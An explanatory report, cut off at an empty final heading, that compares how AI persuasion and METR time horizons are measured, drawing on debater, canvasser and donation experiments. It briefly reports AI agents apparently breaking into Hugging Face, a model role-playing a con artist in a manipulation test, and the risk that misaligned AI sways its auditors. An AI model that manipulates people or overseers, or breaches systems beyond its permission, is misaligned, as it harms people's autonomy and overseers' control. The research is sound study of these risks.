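# Comparing trends in AI persuasion and AI autonomy: different scales and common thresholds

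## What is claimed when people say AI persuasion arrives first?

AI persuasion is the ability of an AI system to change what people believe or do, usually by talking with them. In this report, AI autonomy means the ability to complete long tasks without human help. Many people who follow AI expect persuasion to become formidable before other abilities do. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this might lead to strange outcomes. A copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views.

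Altman did not define superhuman persuasion, and people immediately disagreed about how near it was. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023), a Fox News article, quotes several commentators on the AI of autumn 2023. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for preparedness against threats, thought some AI technology was "already at that point". Aiden Buzzetti, president of a political group, the Bull Moose Project, thought there was "nothing to it right now".

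The opposite guess is that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. One argument for this is that humans are harder to beat at persuasion because they evolved for it. Persuading others has probably always helped people to survive and have children, so natural selection has had time to tune the human mind for it, whereas it hardly selected anyone for proving theorems. Another argument is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The second argument is weaker, because a developer can ask people for their opinion before and after a chat and have a usable reward within minutes,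 although it takes months to confirm that a change of opinion lasts.

Some forecasters hold half of this rival view. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a forum essay, describes a period of several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. Its passage on timing does not rank persuasion. The mathematical part of the forecast may already have come true. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude model and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a major result. If the report is correct, there is a good case that AI has passed the human level in mathematics, as there is for persuasion in text chat. Which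 came first then depends on what level counts and when each ability reached it.

Neither guess mentions autonomy. Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence, which has no agreed measure. Autonomy does have a widely followed numerical trend. It also matters to people concerned with AI risk, because a system that can work for days without supervision can also do damage during that time. However, the trend comes largely from software tasks, so it is closer to the programming in the rival guess than to general intelligence. It can therefore test Altman's guess only indirectly.

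The order in which AI persuasion and autonomy arrive matters because they call for different safeguards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI system with misaligned objectives (goals its developers did not intend) could sway the people who audit it. If AI becomes able to do that while it still needs human help with long tasks, the early danger is its influence on human decisions. The first safeguards then have to protect those decisions, for instance through audits that do not rest on one person's conversation with the model, or limits on who may run persuasive systems in an election. If long unsupervised work comes first, developers first need containment, meaning restrictions on what an AI agent can reach and monitoring that can stop it.

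Safety work also tends to follow dangers that have already appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. Growth sped up after a July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harm from persuasion might not produce such a visible incident. When Altman discussed persuasion again in October 2025, he was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

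### Two kinds of measurement

Researchers measure a persuader's effect as the average change in attitude or behaviour it causes, compared with a control group. To measure attitudes, they ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI persuader. They usually report the effect on attitudes in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on that scale. They can also report a human percentile, the share of a stated group of human performers whom the system outperforms. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors, AI systems shifted attitudes by 4.6 pp more than elite competitive debaters did.

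METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by the length of tasks. A task's human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the estimated human time of tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the figure literally, because METR's collection held few very long tasks and METR had often guessed their human times. METR has since added much longer tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of their paper that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

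### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions that can be drawn from such numbers depend on the kind of scale they form, and temperature provides an example of each kind. Suppose someone without a thermometer dips a hand into four bowls of water and lines them up from coldest to hottest. The line is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the bowls but doesn't show whether the gap between the two coldest is larger than the gap between the two hottest.

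Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful too, so the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C. Ratios are still not meaningful, because the zero is a convention. Water at 20 °C has twice the Celsius reading of water at 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Kelvin is a ratio scale, since its zero is the lowest temperature that physics allows. The same two temperatures are about 293 K and 283 K, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

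"Hotter" therefore needs only an ordinal scale, while "warming faster" needs at least an interval scale and "twice as hot" needs a ratio scale.

People use hours and percentage points to draw conclusions about ability, which need not rise evenly with either measure. Human time is a ratio scale of duration, since twelve hours is twice six hours, but it is a weaker scale of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's time horizons and found that AI systems get from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each step multiplies the horizon by ten. A persuasive effect of zero percentage points means that the persuader changed nothing on average, but nothing guarantees that a persuader needs as much extra skill to go from 5 pp to 10 pp as from 10 pp to 15 pp. A rank among human persuaders is only ordinal,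 so a system that narrowly beats the best debater has the same rank as one that beats the same debater by a wide margin.

### Thresholds and crossing dates

Saying that a capability has arrived requires a threshold, which is a stated level of the capability that counts as arrival. The crossing date is when the best available system first reaches it.

"Superhuman" must specify which humans, in what medium and under what conditions before it can serve as a threshold. In text chat on British policy questions, AI has been more persuasive than elite debaters. But when experimenters in the same research limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it only tied with coached debaters, so it did not cross the threshold of being more persuasive than them under those limits.

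People can also mean different things by persuasion. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains both the statement that frontier AI "does not currently exhibit superhuman persuasion" and the view that blackmail and bribery are the most effective persuasion of all. An experiment in which strangers exchange arguments about policy cannot settle a claim about blackmail, and two people who disagree over whether AI has "superpersuasion" may have different acts in mind.

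AI can also cross a threshold before anyone notices. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that people will probably recognise superhuman mathematics, for example when a system rigorously proves what humans cannot, but that the same level could go unseen in fields where answers are hard to check. Persuasion is one of those fields. Testing whether AI beats experts took an experiment with thousands of participants, and a positive result shows only that the crossing happened by then, possibly well before. Autonomy crossings can also be dated late, because METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For either ability, the evidence therefore places the crossing between the last test that the best systems failed and the first that a system passed.

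### Ahead now, improving faster, or dangerous sooner

When people say AI persuasion arrives first, they can mean that it is ahead of AI autonomy now, that it is improving faster, or that it will reach a dangerous level sooner. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The claim that AI persuasion is "ahead now" compares the levels of persuasion and autonomy on one date. Clark (2026) comes close to this claim in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, by writing that AI systems are now better than humans at text-based persuasion, though humans can match them if researchers place artificial constraints on the AI. The claim also needs a matching comparison with humans for autonomy. Measured this way, persuasion is ahead if the best systems outperform a larger share of comparable experts at persuasion than at long tasks. A time horizon of 12 hours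 does not give that share for long tasks, because it measures only the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time.

Other evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, but it still described people as central to the work. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In mathematics, however, AI may have done something no human had managed. Persuasion is therefore ahead if the test of autonomy is judgement-heavy research, but it may not be if the test is formal proof.

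The claim that AI persuasion is "improving faster" than AI autonomy compares two rates, so it needs a shared scale on which equal differences mean the same thing for both abilities. Without such a scale, the claim is neither true nor false, and more data would not fix that. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* compared 19 models on 707 political issues and reported persuasion in percentage points, while Cotra estimates that time horizons on software tasks, which are measured in hours, grew by a little under two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025.

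Doubling times don't solve the problem of different units, because attitude shifts have a ceiling, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling. In the experiments with debaters, AI shifted attitudes by about 13 pp relative to the control group. Three doublings would take that to 104 pp, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Persuasion would therefore eventually fall behind on this measure, however dangerous it had become.

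The claim that AI persuasion will become "dangerous sooner" than AI autonomy compares the dates on which the two abilities cross their danger thresholds. It is true if persuasion crosses first. This claim bears most directly on safeguards, and it also requires the least from the scales. Each scale only has to show whether the best system is above or below the threshold, so it needs to put systems in order but not measure the distances between them. The dates themselves are directly comparable. Altman's sentence has this form, except that his thresholds are human levels rather than levels of danger.

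Reaching human-level persuasion can be very different from becoming dangerous. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so a system can beat experts in a chat and still have little lasting effect on opinion. A system that is mediocre at debate could still be dangerous if officials had come to rely on its advice because that advice was usually good.

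Persuasion could be ahead now and still reach a dangerous level after autonomy does. Suppose that dangerous persuasion means changing minds for a year, and dangerous autonomy means working unsupervised for a working month, about 167 hours. From a horizon of 12 hours, a month is slightly less than four doublings away, or roughly two years at the pace Cotra gives. If the durability of persuasion barely improved in that time, autonomy would reach its threshold first, even though AI had been more persuasive than human debaters from the start.

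Different thresholds would reverse the order in which the two capabilities arrive. If AI only has to out-argue online survey workers to count as persuasive, but has to run a company for a year to count as autonomous, persuasion arrives first because of how the thresholds were worded. A fair comparison needs a common threshold, meaning that the threshold for each capability comes from the same rule, such as outperforming nine in ten professionals at the task or being able to cause a stated amount of harm.

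## What do persuasion scores measure?

A persuasion score depends on the persuader, audience, issue, medium and point of comparison. Researchers can also report the same outcome as a percentage-point shift, standardised effect, odds ratio, win rate, rank, human percentile or sum of money. A system can look far better than people in one form and about equal to them in another.

### Shifts in percentage points

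The simplest persuasion score is the shift in attitude compared with a control group. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy at 50 out of 100 on average, talk with a persuader, and then rate it at 64. A control group that talks about something unrelated moves from 50 to 51. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 13 pp. Subtracting the control group's change removes movement that would have happened anyway, for instance because answering a question twice makes some people reconsider.

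The score depends on the comparison group. If the second group had talked with a human who moved them by 8 points, the same AI would have scored 6 pp. That figure is the AI's lead over a human persuader, while 13 pp is its effect compared with no persuasion, so it makes no sense to rank one against the other.

The maximum score on this measure depends on where the audience starts, because the average shift cannot exceed the average distance to the top of the scale. A persuader who convinced everyone completely would score 50 pp with an audience that starts at an average of 50, but only 20 pp with one that starts at 80.

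Starting attitudes can matter well below that ceiling too. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read either neutral texts or arguments from language models with different training. The texts covered ten divisive issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The effect of the training depended on what participants had thought beforehand, so a single average per model leaves out part of the result.

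### Four experiments with human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, and published their analysis plans before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

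In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. The researchers measured attitudes by averaging three agreement ratings. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

The human persuaders came from five classes:

- Random laypeople, whom the researchers recruited on Prolific, a website for paid survey participants.
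- Selected laypeople, who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters, among them competitors from world championships. They researched the issues in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for bonuses of £1,000.
- Coached elite debaters, who also had a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have said at key moments.
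- Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

AI was more persuasive than all of them. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 pp compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5), and AI moved them by a further 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5). No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The result also held in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups examined.

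The second experiment tested whether AI's speed explained its lead. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the message length and delayed the replies of some AI persuaders, matching both to the debaters in the first experiment. The table compares each persuader's effect with that of unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Effect relative to unrestricted AI |
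|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 (reference) |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were almost exactly equal. The match in length holds only on average, because models follow word-count instructions loosely. The researchers reset each model's word target every day to offset its earlier errors. For example, a model that averaged 61 words in the first half of the experiment, when the debaters' average was 51, would have a target of 41 for the second half.

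The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have worked too. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for AI's lead itself, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and a persuader who writes more and faster differs in other ways.

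These results leave open whether AI argues better than debaters or just argues more. That distinction matters for comparing skill, where the slowed version is more relevant, but it hardly matters for concerns about an election, since a real chatbot would not be slowed down. The chat interface may also have held the humans back. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so debaters had to compose every message on the spot.

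### Two estimates of AI's lead over debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues report AI's lead over the elite debaters who had no coaching as 4.6 percentage points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. Both comparisons use the same debater conversations but different sets of AI conversations.

The 6.0 pp figure compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The 4.6 pp figure comes from a statistical model that pools the first three experiments to estimate a single AI effect. AI seems to have done a little worse in the later conversations, so pooling compares the debaters with a slightly weaker AI. The AI's effect averaged 13.9 pp over the first two experiments and was about 12.8 pp in the third, calculated by adding its lead over the canvassers to the canvassers' own effect.

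The 6.0 pp figure is the better estimate of AI's lead over these debaters, because random assignment within one experiment gave both sides the same kind of participants at the same time. The pooled figure draws on more data, but it includes participants who could not have been assigned to an uncoached debater, and the experiments did not all use the same AI models. It suits a summary of how AI compares with several classes of human. The researchers found no meaningful disagreement between the experiments, so the gap between the two figures gives a fair idea of how much a reasonable choice of analysis can change the result.

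### Money donated

The fourth experiment measured how much money participants donated. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0).

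The ratio of the two is 3.2, which supports the headline that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers. In the third experiment, AI moved attitudes by about 12.8 pp and canvassers from the same firm moved them by 6.9 pp, a ratio of 1.9. A journalist could therefore correctly write "three times as effective" or "about twice as effective" from the same paper.

The donation experiment used only the model that had performed best earlier, with new instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves, and its topic was a popular charity instead of a disputed policy. Any of these differences could have widened the gap, so we can't yet conclude that AI is especially good at persuading people to give money.

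Ratios are also unstable when the smaller number is uncertain. With AI's lead held at the estimated 14.7 pence, AI was 2.3 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect is at the top of its interval, and almost 11 times as effective if it is at the bottom. The lead is much better established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

An AI that is "three times as effective" as canvassers raises less than three times as much money, because people in the control group also donate. If they gave 40 pence on average, the canvassers' participants would give 46.6 pence and the AI's would give 61.3 pence, only 1.3 times as much. The bonus also limits the effect that can be measured, because participants can't give more than the whole pound. And someone who gives 20 pence of unexpected money might not give £20 of their savings.

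Counting donors and counting money can give different results. Compared with the canvassers, AI increased the share of participants who gave anything by 6.0 pp and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence. The two measures differed more in an OpenAI test in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get GPT-4o, rather than a person, to hand over some of an imaginary $100. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a report on safety tests published with the model, states that o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but extracted only 9% of the available money. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the version of o1 with safety measures got paid more often than the version without them (27% against 24%) but took less money (4% against 5%), so which version is more manipulative depends on the measure.

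### Months after the conversation

Nearly all persuasion scores come from ratings that people give right after the attempt. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back, and 2,782 from the policy experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9). Only AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero.

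AI's lead thus shrank by almost three quarters, from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4). The ratio of AI's effect to the human effect grew from about 1.8 to almost 5, because the human effect nearly disappeared. This ratio is arithmetically correct but worthless, since the true human effect may well be zero and a ratio to zero has no meaning.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. The estimated difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage for AI remains possible.

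Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, and many participants did not return. However, people in the policy experiments returned at similar rates whether they had talked with AI or with a human, and AI's advantage remained after the researchers corrected for dropout. A larger limitation is that participants had at most a few short conversations with the persuaders, while some people talk with a chatbot every day. These data don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

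It is also uncertain how many people would have such conversations, and a score in percentage points per conversation measures only the effect on those who do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that persuasion in the institute's own study worked best in long exchanges full of information, which people may not choose to have outside a paid survey.

### Standardised effects and odds ratios

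To compare studies with different rating scales, researchers often divide the shift by a standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings are spread. The result, Cohen's d, has no unit. A shift of 13 pp is a d of 0.65 if the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.43 if it is 30 points. The same shift therefore gets a lower score on an issue that divides the audience more.

Choices in the analysis can also change the spread. Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each participant's attitude change over ten issues before comparing groups. Such averages vary less from person to person than answers on a single issue do, so a given shift produces a larger d than it would in a single-issue experiment. Dividing by the standard deviation also doesn't remove the effect of the rating scale's ceiling, because the ceiling still limits how large the shift can be.

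Other researchers count how often persuasion succeeds and report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. An odds ratio is one persuader's odds of success divided by another's.

Odds ratios are easy to misread. Dalmiere and colleagues cite two figures from an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 debated with people and had personal information about them. GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These sound like two findings, but they appear to be one. Increasing even odds by 81.2% gives odds of 1.812, and

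1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

An odds ratio of 1.812 means that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher, not that AI persuaded 81.2% more people. The change in the number of people persuaded depends on the starting rate. The same odds ratio raises a 50% success rate to 64%, a 10% rate to 17% and a 90% rate to 94%. Odds ratios also have no upper limit, so a large one can reflect a small change in the number of people persuaded. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten but adds fewer than one person in a hundred.

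There is a standard formula for turning an odds ratio (OR) into a standardised effect:

d = ln(OR) × √3 / π

For an odds ratio of 1.812, the formula gives 0.594 × 0.551, or 0.33. It assumes that attitudes follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and that a "success" means passing some point on that curve. Dalmiere and colleagues used the result to decide how many participants they needed. They also chose issues on which people had changed their minds most often in Salvi and colleagues' experiment.

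In Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones (d = −0.01). A small open model trained on persuasive arguments did have an effect, beating a version trained only on conspiracy texts by d = 0.30. One likely reason for GPT-4's poor result is that these participants read a finished text and nobody answered their objections. Dalmiere and colleagues cite an argument that persuasion scores are not comparable between systems that differ in interactivity. The formula puts both results in the same unit, but it doesn't correct for the difference between a text and a debate.

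### Win rates and ranks

A win rate is the share of contests that judges award to a persuader, and it depends on the opponents. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), OpenAI's o3 won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experimenters balanced which side each model argued, so the differences come from the opponents and chance.

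The model used as the opponent can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI had people choose the more persuasive of two short political messages, one by the model being tested and the other by the version of GPT-4o then in public use. OpenAI's o1 won 47.1% of these comparisons in the o1 system card of December 2024 and 53.3% in the o3-mini system card soon after. OpenAI updates GPT-4o from time to time, so o1 may have been compared with a different version the second time, though a difference of six points could also come from the choice of messages or raters.

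A persuasion score depends as much on the judges as on the opponents. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating* (2024) entered AI systems and ten human debaters in a tournament and gave them Elo ratings, a method from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. It produced two rankings, one from an automated judge and one from human judges, who applied different criteria. The best AI systems matched or surpassed the humans in both rankings. Software transcribed the human debaters' speeches, so neither kind of judge could reward a good voice.

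Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) show in *This House Debates AI* how far a win rate and a rank can diverge. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. In each debate, one side argued for a motion and the other against it, over six turns. Five raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

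The model won 51.2% of the time. This figure presumably counts the 500 individual verdicts, with 256 for the model, because 100 debates could only produce a whole-number percentage. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%. The actual interval would probably be wider, because five people judged each debate and their verdicts are not independent. By win rate, the model was about as good as its opponents.

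The model ranked sixth out of 21 by average score, ahead of three quarters of the human debaters. This may be partly because of the 11 qualities that raters scored. The model generally did better than humans on clarity, confidence and formality but only equalled them on most matters of substance, including how convincing it was. Polished presentation can raise the average score without winning many more debates. The rank is also uncertain, because each of the 20 people took part in only about five of the 100 debates.

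Neither number measures how far anyone changed their mind. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they chose as the winner, whether human or AI, but this does not establish whether they chose that side because its argument had changed their mind or came to agree with it after choosing it.

A debater can't rank above first or win more than 100% of debates, however wide the winning margins become. Adding weaker contestants raises a debater's win rate and makes the same rank sound better, such as sixth out of 41 instead of sixth out of 21, even though the debater hasn't changed.

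### Human percentiles

OpenAI used to report persuasion as a human percentile, using a test built on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. According to the o1 system card, OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The percentile was the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply got a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one.

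Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* lists the early scores. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. The 82% in the headline was o3-mini's score. OpenAI's system cards give only a range, the 80th to 90th percentile, for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. The December 2024 card also places o1-mini in that range, above the 77th percentile reported in the article, so small differences between these scores mean little.

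The headline also overstates what the test measured. OpenAI compared individual replies, not the people who wrote them, and the quality of a forum user's replies may vary from day to day. The evaluators had not posted the opinions themselves, and they graded how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it had changed their minds. If every AI reply earned a 3 and every human reply a 2, the AI would be at the 100th percentile even though evaluators considered its arguments middling.

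OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion at the 95th percentile, and none of the models reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. By then the company was revising how it tested real-world persuasion risks, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a repost of a news report. The ChangeMyView scores are now mainly of historical interest because they cover single written replies by models from 2022 to early 2025.

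A system's percentile among persuaders can be far higher than its percentile among replies. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 percentage points on average and elite debaters by 8.3. Attitude change varies a great deal between participants, whoever they talk with. If it had a standard deviation of 20 points, a random AI conversation would beat a random debater's conversation only about 58% of the time. But averaged over many conversations, the AI changes attitudes more than almost every debater.

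AI's lead in percentiles depends on how much debaters differ from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.7 pp between debaters. In a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the median, which here is 1.6 pp. A debater at the 50th percentile moves attitudes by 8.3 pp, so one at the 99th moves them by 9.9 pp. That 1.6 pp gap is only slightly larger than the 1.4 pp difference between the two estimates of AI's lead.

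AI's score of 13.9 pp is (13.9 − 8.3) / 0.7 = 8 standard deviations above the average debater's. If debaters' scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in a quadrillion would match it. The experiment had only 56 uncoached debaters, too few to test whether the distribution holds at such extremes.

The 0.7 pp is the average spread across the classes of human persuaders. The researchers used it because, with about 18 conversations per debater, the statistical model estimated the spread among debaters as zero. If the spread among debaters were 5 pp, the same AI with the same effect on the same participants would be at about the 87th percentile.

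When the spread is only 0.7 pp, a percentile is a poor measure of progress. A system that improved from 8.3 pp to 9.9 pp would rise from the 50th percentile to the 99th, and people would reasonably see this as a dramatic improvement. If it then improved to 20 pp, a gain more than six times as large, its percentile would rise by less than one point.

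## What does a time horizon measure?

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty in hours of skilled human work. The calculation doesn't include the AI system's own working time.

### Tasks, people and runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced time horizons with 170 tasks, and METR enlarged the collection to 228 in January 2026. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains a list of commands, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes just under an hour. Speeding up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. A computer can score all of the tasks.

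METR times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years of experience to complete them as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

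The AI system consists of a model and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. METR runs the system six times on each task and counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, the pass mark represents human performance.

METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task with human time t. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more able system. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by β, so a system with a large β goes quickly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer.

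At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The 50% time horizon, h, is therefore the human time at which α = β log₂(h), so h = 2^(α/β).

### 50% and 80% horizons

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6. An eight-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 and the chance of success is 65%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

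| Human time of the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 2 hours | 86% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

The 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of about five.

This ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. With a β of 0.6, the model's 50% horizon would be about 20 hours.

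The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and that curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. In a note METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, explains that a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very hard tasks. The extra successes on long tasks make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. A fall in the 80% horizon therefore doesn't prove that a system has become less reliable on short tasks.

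The formula gives the example system a 99% horizon of just under five minutes. METR doesn't report such figures because it would need far more tasks to check them. Kwa estimates that checking them would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect system would succeed only 98% of the time and would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

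### Hours of difficulty

A time horizon measures how much human work an AI system can replace with a 50% chance of success. In a note, Kwa rejects the idea that a horizon of 12 hours means an AI can work alone for 12 hours, which is how people often read it. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent could finish a 12-hour task in two hours. It could also work on the task for a week and fail.

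METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The time horizon has some claim to measure autonomy because it partly reflects how well a system recovers from its mistakes, which it must do when nobody is supervising it. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in 16. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts are better evidence that the kind of failure changed than of how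 much it changed.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across 26 systems. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

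A system that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so someone who used an agent for a cyberattack would gain much less from retrying than if every run were a coin toss. With coin tosses, three tries would give them an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How precise the hours are

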